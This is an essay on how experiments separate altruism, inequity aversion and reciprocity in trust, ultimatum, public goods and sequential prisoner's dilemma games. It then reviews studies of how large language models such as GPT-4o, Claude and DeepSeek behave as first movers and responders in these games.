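In the sequential prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a selfish responder defects whatever the first mover has done. An altruistic responder values each dollar the first mover gets *a* times as much as a dollar of its own, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

If the first mover cooperated, the responder can cooperate, which gives each player 3 and is worth 3 + 3a to the responder. Or it can defect, which gives it 5 and the first mover nothing. It cooperates if

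3 + 3a ≥ 5, so a ≥ 2/3

If the first mover defected, cooperating gives the responder nothing and the first mover 5, which is worth 5a. Defecting gives each player 1, which is worth 1 + a. The responder cooperates if

5a ≥ 1 + a, so a ≥ 1/4

An altruist with a = 0.5 defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector, which is the reverse of reciprocity. This is because a responder who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and the first mover gains 4, while a responder who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 and the first mover gains only 3.

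Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion gives a different pattern. In their model, a player subtracts β from its own payoff for each dollar it is ahead of the other player and α for each dollar it is behind. If the first mover cooperates, the responder gets 3 by cooperating, with no inequality. By defecting it gets 5 but is 5 ahead, which is worth 5 − 5β, so it cooperates if β is at least 0.4. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, give the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − S). If the first mover defects, cooperating would leave the responder with nothing and 5 behind, so it never cooperates. To an observer, this responder would look like it was reciprocating, although it cares only about the final payoffs.

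The same motives affect the first move. Suppose the first mover expects the responder to answer defection with defection, and to answer cooperation with cooperation with probability p. A selfish first mover expects 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if p is at least 1/3. An altruist with a = 0.5 cooperates whatever the value of p, because it values being exploited at 2.5, half the responder's payoff of 5, and mutual defection at only 1.5. An inequity-averse first mover is more cautious than a selfish one because it also dislikes earning less than the responder. With α = 0.6, it values being exploited at −3 and cooperates only if p is at least 2/3.

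| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Cooperates if p is at least 1/3 | Defects | Defects |
| Moderate altruist (a = 0.5) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Strong altruist (a = 0.8) | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Inequity-averse (α = 0.6, β = 0.5) | Cooperates if p is at least 2/3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Reciprocal | Depends on what it expects | Cooperates | Defects |

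All five players might cooperate when they move first, so an experimenter can infer little about motive from a cooperative first move. When they move second, three of the five return cooperation. A player's reply to defection distinguishes the strong altruist from the other two, but inequity aversion and reciprocity still produce identical replies. To separate those two, an experimenter has to change how the first move came about while keeping the payoffs the same.

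Like inequity aversion, concern for the worse-off player can look like reciprocity. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2011) discuss a model by Charness and Rabin in which people care about the total payoff and about whoever ends up with least. In the game above, returning cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6 and the smaller payoff from 0 to 3. Cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 5 but lowers the smaller payoff from 1 to 0. Someone who cares enough about the worse-off player will therefore cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

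### Subtracting altruism from trust

The trust game raises the same difficulty in both positions. In the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 28 of the 32 first movers sent more than the minimum of $1. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, note that 11 of the 28 responders who received these larger sums returned more than the first mover had sent. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing suspected that first movers would send less if they thought harder about the game, so they changed how they presented it and used a questionnaire to prompt strategic reasoning. To their surprise, none of the changes reduced the amount sent.

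A first mover who sends $5 may hope to profit or just want the other person to have $15. A responder who returns $7 may be repaying a kindness or feel uncomfortable about having so much more than the other player.

EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes how the economist James Cox separated altruism from reciprocity in 2004 by comparing the trust game with two control games. Different people played each game.

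- **The first control.** The first mover can send money, which the experimenters triple as usual, but the responder can't return any. Hope of a return can't explain what people send here, so sending more in the trust game is evidence of trust.
- **The second control.** The first mover makes no decision. The experimenters give each pair the same amounts that a pair in the trust game had after the first mover's choice, without telling them where the amounts came from. The responder can then give money to the first mover. There is no kindness to repay, so returning more in the trust game is evidence of reciprocity.

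Suppose a first mover in the trust game sends $6 of its $10. It keeps $4, and the responder has $28, its own $10 plus $18 from the tripled transfer. In the second control, a responder starts with $28 and its partner with $4. If the trust-game responder returns $12 and the control responder gives $8, the method attributes $4 to reciprocity. The remaining $8 could come from altruism or inequity aversion, because both depend only on how much each player has, which is the same in both games. So Cox's method isolates reciprocity from all concerns about outcomes but doesn't show which of those concerns explains the rest.

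In the trust game, 26 of 32 first movers sent something, and 13 of them sent all $10. In the first control, first movers could get nothing back, but 19 of 30 still sent something. In the second, 13 of 32 responders gave money to a partner who had done nothing for them. Cox found that first movers sent more when responders could return money, and that responders returned more when the first mover had chosen to send them money. He concluded that altruism, trust and reciprocity all played a part.

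A recent replication supported only half of that conclusion. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the three games online with a non-university sample in the United States. First movers again sent less when the responder couldn't return anything. But responders who received the money automatically did not send back significantly less than those whose first mover had chosen to send it. This makes the evidence for reciprocity in the trust game much weaker than the evidence for trust, although it doesn't prove that the difference between the two groups of responders is zero.

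The comparison may also depend on how researchers handle inequality. A generous first mover makes itself poorer and the responder richer, so responders who are treated more generously also face more inequality. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, extended Cox's design to compare responders who faced the same initial inequality, and did find reciprocity.

Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had the same people play several games instead of comparing different groups. Each of their 359 students, in Russia, South Africa and the United States, divided 100 units in a dictator game, played it again with the experimenters tripling the gift, and played one side of a trust game. On average, students gave 24 units when the gift was tripled but the recipient couldn't return any of it, and senders in the trust game sent 45. By simple subtraction,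 unconditional kindness would account for just over half of the money sent.

First movers' expectations also suggest that sending money was often more than an investment. Of those who sent something, 38% expected to get back less than they sent, 26% expected to break even and 36% expected a profit. The experimenters tripled the money sent, and responders returned an average of 27% of the tripled amount. That is about 81 cents for each dollar sent, a loss, as the first group expected.

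Ashraf and colleagues looked at what predicted each person's behaviour instead of relying on subtraction, which assumes that the motives add up. Expected returns explained most of the variation in what first movers sent, and unconditional kindness also contributed. For responders, generosity as a dictator mattered most, and reciprocity played a comparatively small part.

That last result depends on measuring reciprocity narrowly, as returning a larger fraction after receiving more. A responder who always returns a third gives $10 to someone who sent $10 and $5 to someone who sent $5. Many people would call that reciprocity, but it doesn't qualify under this measure.

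Comparing games also assumes that people see the control as the same situation with one feature removed. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they perceived the two games. Their perceptions of the same game differed substantially and depended on the order in which they played the games. A first mover who sees the dictator game as a request for charity and the trust game as a business deal may send different amounts for reasons unrelated to trust.

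### Replies to cooperation and defection

The trust game provides little evidence about how people respond to unkindness. If the first mover sends nothing, the responder keeps its own $10 and has no decision to make. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the responder can reply to defection as well as cooperation, so researchers can measure responses to both unkindness and kindness.

To isolate these motives, experimenters have people play once or change partners between rounds. With a lasting partner, even a self-interested responder has good reason to cooperate now so that the other will cooperate later. According to *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, moving in turn instead of simultaneously raised cooperation between lasting partners by around 40 percentage points in indefinitely repeated dilemmas when the incentive to cooperate was moderate. It made little difference when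 that incentive was very weak or very strong.

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) varied the payoffs and compared British with American participants. The first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than anything else they examined. In their experiment and two others that Blanco and colleagues cite, between 94% and 96% of responders defected after the first mover defected. Clark and Sefton took their results as support for reciprocity over unconditional altruism, since an altruist would care about a defector's payoff too.

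Whether an altruist would cooperate with a defector depends on the payoffs. By the reasoning above, an altruist returns cooperation if a is at least (T − R)/(R − S), and cooperates with a defector if a is at least (P − S)/(T − P). If the second threshold is higher than the first, an altruist whose a lies between them cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, just as a reciprocal player would.

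Gächter and colleagues collected data that can test this. People on an American online labour platform played eight sequential dilemmas with different payoffs and learned no results until the end. The 106 who finished chose a reply to each possible first move. On average across the games, 38% of their plans were to cooperate only if the first mover did (conditional cooperation), 45% were to defect either way, and 12% were to cooperate either way. The remaining 5% were to do the opposite of the first mover, as the moderate altruist does in the table.

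Conditional cooperation was most common, at 48%, in a game with T = 600, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 40. A responder who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 100 tokens and the first mover gains 460, while one who cooperates with a defector gives up 360 and the first mover gains only 200. Anyone who values the first mover's payoff at least 0.22 times as much as their own, but no more than their own, will therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so conditional cooperation in this game is not evidence against altruism.

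Cooperating with cooperators but not with defectors was least common, at 27%, in a game with T = 800, R = 500, P = 400 and S = 180. In this game, a responder needs an altruism weight of at least 0.94 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 0.55 to cooperate with a defector, so altruism alone can't produce this pattern. The 27% must have had another motive or made a mistake. Inequity aversion is still a possible explanation, since it's enough for responders to put a weight of about 0.48 on their dislike of being ahead, compared with 0.18 in the other game.

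Across the eight games, 74% of people changed their plan at least once, while only 13% always cooperated conditionally and another 13% always defected. People were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would harm the first mover more, and less likely when defecting would gain them more. Gächter and colleagues consider this consistent with models in which people care about how payoffs are distributed. It counts against a fixed rule of always returning cooperation, but not against reciprocity in general, because someone who wants to return a kindness may still consider how much they would give up.

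### What first movers expect

If inequity aversion explained why people return cooperation, the people who return it should also be cautious when they move first. Blanco and colleagues tested this by putting each of 160 participants in both positions. If the first mover defected, both players got £10. If both cooperated, they got £14 each. If only the first mover cooperated, the first mover got £7 and the responder got £17. In some sessions the payoffs were worth half as much. A selfish first mover should cooperate if they think the chance of a cooperative reply is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

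People decided as responders before they decided as first movers. Of the 160 people, 60 cooperated in both positions, 55 defected in both, 27 cooperated only as responders, and 18 cooperated only as first movers. So 72% behaved the same way in both positions, compared with about half expected by chance. Inequity aversion would have predicted the opposite relationship if people's expectations were unrelated to their own preferences.

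But people's expectations were related to their own behaviour. In one version, Blanco and colleagues asked participants to guess how many of the nine others in their session would return cooperation, and paid them for accuracy. Those who went on to cooperate as first movers guessed 6.2 on average, and those who defected guessed 2.7. All 13 people who guessed seven or more cooperated, and all 17 who guessed three or fewer defected. People who returned cooperation also expected more of the others to do so, which psychologists call a consensus effect. A person who cooperates in both positions may therefore be acting on a social preference only as a responder, and cooperating as a first mover out of self-interest because they expect the other person to cooperate in return.

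Another 60 people learned the true number of cooperative responders in their session before making their first move, which removed the effect of mistaken expectations. Of these, 38 made the choice that would earn a selfish, risk-neutral player the most. But given the same information, people who had returned cooperation as responders were about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate as first movers. This result is only weakly significant, but it suggests that some people cooperate partly from a general inclination, and not only because of what they expect to earn.

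Uncertainty about the other player's choice can also affect cooperation. In 1992, Shafir and Tversky published an experiment in which students played one-off prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes after learning what the other player had chosen. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

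Altruism and reciprocity can't easily explain this. Someone who would defect against both a known cooperator and a known defector should also defect without knowing which they face. At most 19% of choices (3% plus 16%) could have come from people who would have cooperated in at least one of the known cases, so roughly half of the cooperation under uncertainty needs another explanation. The students also couldn't have been hoping to earn a cooperative reply, because the other player wouldn't see their choice before choosing. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their own choice could influence the other person's, even when they know it can't. A difference between a person's choices before and after seeing the other's move may therefore partly reflect how people reason under uncertainty.

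### Contributions in groups

Public goods games extend the same question to larger groups. In an experiment that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr published in 2001, each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a joint project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so contributing one cost its owner 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

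This design separates altruism from conditional cooperation more cleanly than many prisoner's dilemmas, because helping the others by a given amount always costs the same. Whatever the others do, an altruist contributes everything if it values their payoffs at least half as much as its own, and nothing otherwise. But half of the participants contributed more when the others contributed more, as would someone who wants to reciprocate or dislikes inequality. About 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did.

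These proportions seem more stable than those in sequential dilemmas. Gächter and colleagues cite a review by Thöni and Volk, who found similar shares of conditional cooperators in 17 public goods experiments with different group sizes and returns.

Conditional cooperation should make it harder for a first mover to exploit a responder. In theory, a self-interested first mover can sometimes contribute little and leave the responder to pay for the project. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested this with pairs in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*. In one version, pairs contributed less in total when they moved in sequence than when they moved at the same time, as theory predicted, but first movers didn't gain the predicted advantage.

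Even a selfish player may have a reason to cooperate conditionally if other players will later see its choice. Gallice and Monzón showed in 2019 that this incentive can sustain full cooperation in a single game if players don't know their place in the sequence. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the idea with 85 people in groups of five. Each person made one choice, which applied to their pairings with all four others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 500 tokens each, and two defectors earned 100 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 600 and the cooperator 50.

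People in the third, fourth and fifth places knew only what the two people before them had chosen. Suppose one of them sees two cooperators and believes that everyone cooperates until they see a defection. If they cooperate, any later players will too, and they will earn 4 × 500 = 2,000 tokens. Each of the three places is equally likely, so on average three people have already cooperated and one is still to choose. Defecting would therefore earn an average of 3 × 600 from the earlier players and 100 from the later one, or 1,900 tokens, so a self-interested player would cooperate. If they knew they were last, they would defect and earn 4 × 600 = 2,400.

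In the experiment, 52.9% of the people who moved first cooperated. Those who moved second cooperated 44.1% of the time after seeing cooperation and 43.5% after seeing defection. Those who moved after that cooperated 37.6% of the time after seeing two cooperators, 37.0% after one cooperator and one defector, and 41.2% after two defectors. People cooperated less the later they moved, but what they had seen made no significant difference.

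Anwar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that classified 48% of people as free riders, about 28% as the strategic players that Gallice and Monzón describe, and 10% as having social preferences. The remaining 14.5% were altruists or hard to classify. The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with the averages, because strategic players should cooperate much more after seeing two cooperators than after seeing a defection.

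In two-player dilemmas, by contrast, about 95% of responders defect after the first mover does. One possible reason for the difference is that people in a group of five couldn't direct their reply at one person. Defecting to punish the previous player would also have hurt three others, some of whom might have cooperated. Reciprocity may be much easier to detect when the responder faces a single first mover.

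### Does it matter whether the first mover chose?

Experimenters can distinguish reciprocity from inequity aversion by keeping the outcome the same and changing the alternatives the first mover had. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher did this in 2003 with four small ultimatum games. In each, the first mover could propose 8/2, keeping 8 points and giving the responder 2. The other proposal was 5/5 in one game, 2/8 in another and 10/0 in a third. In the fourth game it was also 8/2, so the first mover had no real choice.

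If responders cared only about outcomes, they would reject 8/2 equally often in all four games. But 44% rejected it when the first mover could have proposed an equal split, 27% when the alternative was 2/8, 18% when there was no alternative and 9% when the alternative was 10/0. The 18% who rejected an unequal split that the first mover couldn't avoid may have been averse to inequality. The higher rate when an equal split was available suggests that many responders were punishing a choice they considered unfair.

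Cox and Deck found no such effect when people played only one of these games. In their version, the first mover chose between $8/$2 and $5/$5, and 21% of responders rejected the unequal split. In a control where a coin flip chose the split, 23% rejected it. First movers chose the unequal split 64% of the time when the responder could reject it, and dictators, whose choice could not be rejected, chose it 70% of the time. The difference was not significant, so fear of punishment didn't seem to matter much either.

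The coin-flip result is weak evidence on its own, because only 13 responders in the control faced the unequal split, and three rejected it. A sample that small could easily miss a large difference. But people also rejected a chosen unequal split less often than in the 2003 experiment, and Cox and Deck looked for the reason. Neither asking responders to decide in advance nor presenting the game as a sale made a significant difference. In the sale version, buyers turned down 7 of 17 high prices.

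Another difference was that participants in the 2003 experiment decided on all four games together. Seeing 8/2 next to several alternatives may have drawn their attention to what the first mover could have done instead. Cox and Deck conclude that whether people punish unkind intentions depends on the context of the decision. In trust games, they also found that whether people rewarded kindness depended on how anonymous they were, but not on how much money was at stake.

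*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) tests whether people still reward a kind act when the person they would reward did not make the decision personally. In a modified trust game, lenders could decide for themselves or delegate the decision to a person or an automated algorithm. Borrowers were less likely to repay after a delegated decision, and the drop was larger when the lender had delegated to an algorithm than to a person, even though the financial incentives were the same. Borrowers said that lenders who delegated seemed less involved and seemed to have put in less effort. Lenders, however, were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

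## Does an AI model offer and accept by the same standard?

We expect someone who considers an even split fair to offer about half and reject offers far below that. People in ultimatum games roughly do this, offering about 40% of the sum on average and often rejecting offers below 20%. Some AI models offer as much as people do but accept almost anything, so a player who moves first against them can keep nearly the whole sum.

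### Giving $50 and accepting $1

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same questions in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. Two of the models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) were much smaller than the others (OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3). Each model stated how much of $100 it would give as dictator in the dictator game and offer as first mover in the ultimatum game, and the smallest offer it would accept as responder. In a public goods game, each model chose how much of $20 to contribute to a project that paid each of four players 50 cents for every dollar contributed.

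Wang and colleagues collected 100 valid answers to each question and compared them with human data that Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) used in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. The table shows how each model differed from people. "Similar" means Wang and colleagues reported no significant difference.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Ultimatum offer | Lowest offer accepted | Public goods contribution |
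|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher | Similar | Lower | Similar |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | Similar | Similar | Higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Similar | Similar | Lower | Similar |

GPT-4o and Qwen gave more than people did when the other player had no veto, but as responders they were willing to accept less than people were. GPT-4o consistently gave $50 as dictator. As responder, it named $1 as the least it would accept in all 100 runs, even though its instructions included an example in which the responder accepts $40.

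For an assistant with these habits, the first-mover gap depends almost entirely on how much of the surplus the other side demands when it opens. Suppose the assistant represents the owner of the camera, whose sale creates a surplus of $100. If it opens, it asks $250 and gains $50. If the buyer's assistant opens with an ultimatum of $201, the owner's assistant accepts and gains $1, so its first-mover gap is $49. If the buyer's assistant opens at $250 instead, the gap is zero.

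*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) found a similar combination in Gemma-7B, a small Google model. Gemma played both sides of ultimatum games over sums from 2 to 10, and each game was repeated 100 times. It offered between 46% and 48% of the sum on average when the prompts gave the players male or female identities. As responder, it accepted almost any positive offer.

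### Altruism, self-interest or agreeableness?

The models could name any minimum acceptable offer from $0 to $100, and GPT-4o always chose $1. Accepting $1 doesn't show generosity, because refusing would cost the responder $1 and the first mover $99, so a selfish player and an altruist would both accept. An offer of nothing would separate them. An altruist would accept it, because refusing only takes $100 away from the other player, while a selfish responder gains nothing either way. A minimum of $1 is the standard answer for a selfish player, although the wording of the question may have discouraged an answer of zero.

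Neither self-interest nor the simplest kind of altruism can explain why GPT-4o gives money away as dictator. A dictator that values the other player's dollars at a fixed fraction of its own would keep all $100, because each dollar is worth more to it kept than given away.

Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion can account for both of GPT-4o's answers, but only with a strong aversion to being ahead and almost none to being behind. A dictator splits the money evenly if β, the aversion to being ahead, is at least 0.5. A responder offered $1 out of $100 would be $98 behind, so it accepts only if 1 − 98α is at least zero, where α is the aversion to being behind. That requires an α of at most about 0.01.

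Corazzini and colleagues estimated a β of 0.542 and an α of 0.454 for Gemma. They give typical human values of 0.2–0.3 for β and 0.6–1.0 for α, so people mind being behind more than being ahead, while Gemma shows the opposite. The estimate of α may even be too high. A responder with an α of 0.454 would refuse anything below about 24% of the sum, and one that accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of 0.125 or less.

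Fear of rejection seems to matter less for these models than for people. People offer more when the other side has a veto, but GPT-4o gave half even without one. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* similarly reports that an older OpenAI model's advice on dividing 10 euros did not respond to strategic risk. A model that expected others to be like itself would also not need to offer half to avoid rejection, since it would itself accept $1.

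Agreeableness is another possible explanation. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and an assistant that avoids disappointing people might make generous offers and accept any offer it receives. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, the responder only named the minimum it would accept, so it had no offer to agree to. A low minimum could still reflect a general tendency to avoid making demands.

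The public goods game gives some evidence against both agreeableness and altruism as general traits. Contributing a dollar cost a player 50 cents and gave the other three a total of $1.50, so anyone who values the others' payoffs at least a third as much as their own should contribute everything. Qwen gave more than people did in both the dictator and ultimatum games, but contributed less than people did here. DeepSeek consistently contributed exactly half of its money, which doesn't fit a fixed degree of altruism either. It may tend to choose the middle of the range. In the dictator game, the middle of the range is also the fair split, so we can't tell from that game whether DeepSeek was following a fairness norm or choosing the middle out of habit.

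The responder's standard was also the easiest to change. Wang and colleagues changed the instruction describing the model as a helpful assistant, for example by making it a female assistant, a child or a mathematician. Across four models and 14 personas, the minimum acceptable offer changed significantly in 29 of 56 comparisons, while contributions to the public good did so in only 7. A model's willingness to accept low offers may therefore reflect the persona in the prompt more than a stable attitude to unfair offers.

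### Sending and returning money

In the trust game, a selfish responder returns nothing, unlike an altruistic one. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in both positions, using the public chat websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The first mover could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the amount sent was tripled, and the responder could return any part of its total. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

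In single encounters, the models and the people all sent about half of their points when they moved first. As responders, the models returned between 23% and 32% of the points they held, compared with 17% for people. If a first mover sends 8 points, the responder holds 36. At these rates, a person would return about 6 points, less than the first mover sent, while the models would return between 8 and 12. The responder would have to return 16 to equalise payoffs, so the models were more generous than people but still kept the larger share.

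This counts against pure payoff maximisation in the responder's position, but the experiment was unusual in that each model played against itself, 30 games at a time. The model therefore produced both the first move and the reply, and never had to decide how to treat money that someone else had sent.

When people knew they would play six rounds with the same partner, they returned 34% in the first round, double the 17% they returned otherwise. ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17–21%. Among people, when a responder returned 10% more, the first mover sent about 14% more in the next round. Without an assigned persona, models playing as responders showed only weak signs of reacting to their partner, and these signs were not consistent across two versions of the repeated game.

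The persona that Ou and colleagues assigned affected the amounts at least twice as much as the choice of model did. When they asked for a selfish player in the one-shot game, Claude returned nothing and ChatGPT-4 returned 7%. When they asked for an unselfish player, the three models returned 37–50%.

Detailed personas also affect how much first movers send. In the best-known early study, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), GPT-4 played 53 people with names, genders and other personal details. According to Ou and colleagues, it sent a median of 70% in the one-shot game, compared with the half that ChatGPT-4 sent without a persona.

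In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used profiles based on a worldwide survey and had models play both positions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the amount returned rose roughly in line with the amount sent, and first movers usually made a profit. This looks like reciprocity, but inequity aversion could produce the same pattern.

A model that gives generously in the dictator game may not do so in the trust game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% of the sum as dictator but invested only 16.4% as first mover in the trust game. By contrast, the students whom Ashraf and colleagues tested sent almost twice as much in the trust game as they gave when the recipient could return nothing.

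An altruist has more reason to send money in the trust game than to give it away in the dictator game, because the recipient gets a multiple of it and may send some back. So concern for the other player is a poor explanation of Llama's 46.4%. The model may have learned that half is the normal answer to a request to divide a sum, but not to a request to invest one.

### Trust in newer models

Some newer models, which reason at length before answering, trusted far less under certain instructions. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) had models play ten rounds as first mover, with $10 to send or keep in each round. The responder was a program that always returned a fixed share (0%, 50% or 100%) of the tripled money. The table shows three models' earnings as a percentage of the maximum possible against each program.

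| Instruction and model | Program returns 0% | Program returns 50% | Program returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit: o1-mini | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Maximise profit: o3-mini | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| Maximise profit: DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 90 | 75 |
| Be helpful: o1-mini | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Be helpful: o3-mini | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| Be helpful: DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 97 | 90 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini sent nothing, or very little, when instructed to maximise profit. A first mover who never sends anything finishes with $100, which is 67% of the $150 available against the program that returned half and 33% of the $300 available against the program that returned everything.

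This was a poor way to maximise profit. Backward induction does recommend sending nothing to a selfish responder, even over ten rounds, but a small transfer in the first round would have shown cheaply whether this responder paid money back. DeepSeek-R1's recorded reasoning included this option. In one example, o1-mini reasoned as if the game had only one round, although Li and colleagues had stated how many rounds remained.

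The "helpful" results help distinguish altruism from conditional trust. Against the program that returned nothing, o1-mini gave up only about $4 of its $100 and o3-mini about $8, so both must have sent very little. An unconditional altruist might have kept sending, because the other side received $3 for every dollar sent. These models sent more to a partner that repaid them than to one that didn't, which fits either reciprocity or a sensible investment strategy.

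Later models differ too much to support a general claim that trust is falling. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports trust scores in ten-round games ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the pot, while OpenAI's newest offered less. These figures describe first movers, so they don't show whether the newer models would still accept $1.

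### Playing the other side first

If an evaluator tests both positions in a single conversation, playing the first can change how a model plays the second. The 2023 version of *A Turing Test*, by Mei and colleagues, reports that chatbots' behaviour changed significantly after they had played the partner's role in an ultimatum or trust game.

A conversation doesn't change a model's trained parameters, but the earlier game remains in the text the model reads before its next choice. A model that has just offered $50 might ask for more as responder to be consistent, because the number 50 acts as an anchor, or because it has considered how the offer looks from the other side. The shift alone doesn't show which of these happened.

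Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the first decision in each game. Ou and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to it, because each chat contained many games and the model played both sides. Studies that put the same people in both positions, such as Blanco and colleagues', can also have it.

### Familiar games and imaginary money

In the earliest tests, models predicted people's choices. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave GPT models a short description of an ultimatum game over $10 and had them complete a sentence about whether a named person accepted. They used 10,000 pairs of names and tested only the responder's position. The largest model predicted that people would almost always accept half or more and rarely accept 10% or less, much as people do. The smallest model's predictions hardly changed with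 the size of the offer.

When GPT-4o named $1, it was choosing as an assistant instead of predicting what a particular person would do. A model can learn that people reject insulting offers and still accept one itself. This could also explain a generous first move, if the model expects a human responder to reject offers that it would accept.

Aher and colleagues warned that the models had "almost certainly" seen descriptions of these experiments in training. They wrote new versions of the other three experiments they simulated, but kept the standard ultimatum game. Researchers still reuse its wording. *BehaviorBench* (2026) and *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) ask the responder for the "minimal amount" it would accept from $100, in almost the same words as Wang and colleagues. A model may therefore recognise the question before it judges what is fair.

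Familiarity with published work on bargaining could lead a model to apply different standards in the two positions. In textbooks, a rational responder accepts any positive amount, while in reported experiments, first movers offer 40–50%. A model that followed the textbooks as responder and the experiments as first mover would behave much like GPT-4o, even if it had no consistent view of fairness. But memory of published results can't easily explain how much GPT-4o gives in the dictator game, where people on average give much less than half.

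The money is imaginary too, which complicates comparisons with people playing for real money. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) notes that in the 1994 experiments by Forsythe and colleagues, people gave more in the dictator game when they weren't playing for real money. Some of the extra generosity researchers find in models may therefore come from comparing models' unpaid answers with people's paid ones.

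Promising a model imaginary payment in the prompt may not matter much. Wang and colleagues found that removing the promise from a separate set of budgeting tasks had no substantial effect on how consistently models chose, but they did not test this in the dictator and ultimatum games.

The stated size of the stakes can still change a model's behaviour. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) scored how willing models were to invest with a partner before any attempt to build trust. Gemini 2.0 scored 58% when the stakes were low and 33% when they were high, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% at both levels. Across the trust-building methods tested, the models' answers to a trust questionnaire had little correlation with how they invested, or a strongly negative one.

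## Does an AI model cooperate first, or only in return?

In a prisoner's dilemma played over several rounds, a model both moves first and responds. In the first round, neither player has seen the other act, so both are first movers. From the second round on, each can respond to the other's earlier moves.

A repeated game is only a partial stand-in for a sequential game, because every move except the last also affects what comes next. For example, a partner that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a player facing this partner for ten rounds earns 30 by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. A selfish player does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which earns 32. A player may therefore return cooperation in rounds two to nine to keep the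 partner cooperating, whereas a responder in a single sequential game always earns less by returning cooperation.

A player in round five knows what its partner did in round four, but not what its partner will do in round five. The player's own earlier moves also influenced its partner's behaviour, so a model that defects often will meet a lot of defection.

The final round comes closest to a single game, provided both players know that it is the last.

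### Cooperation rates and the partners behind them

In April 2026, Affonso published a comparison of 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt included the total number of rounds and both players' moves so far. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters and randomised both the letters and their order, so a model's preference for one letter could not explain the results.

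Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A meta-analysis that Affonso cites found that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in their ability to coordinate and to reason about other players, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the range in cooperation. The more cooperative models also did not demand less in bargaining games.

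Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

These rates also depend on whom the models played. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat. The nine most capable models played only scripted opponents, and played each game once against each opponent.

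Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. For GPT-5 Nano, the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%.

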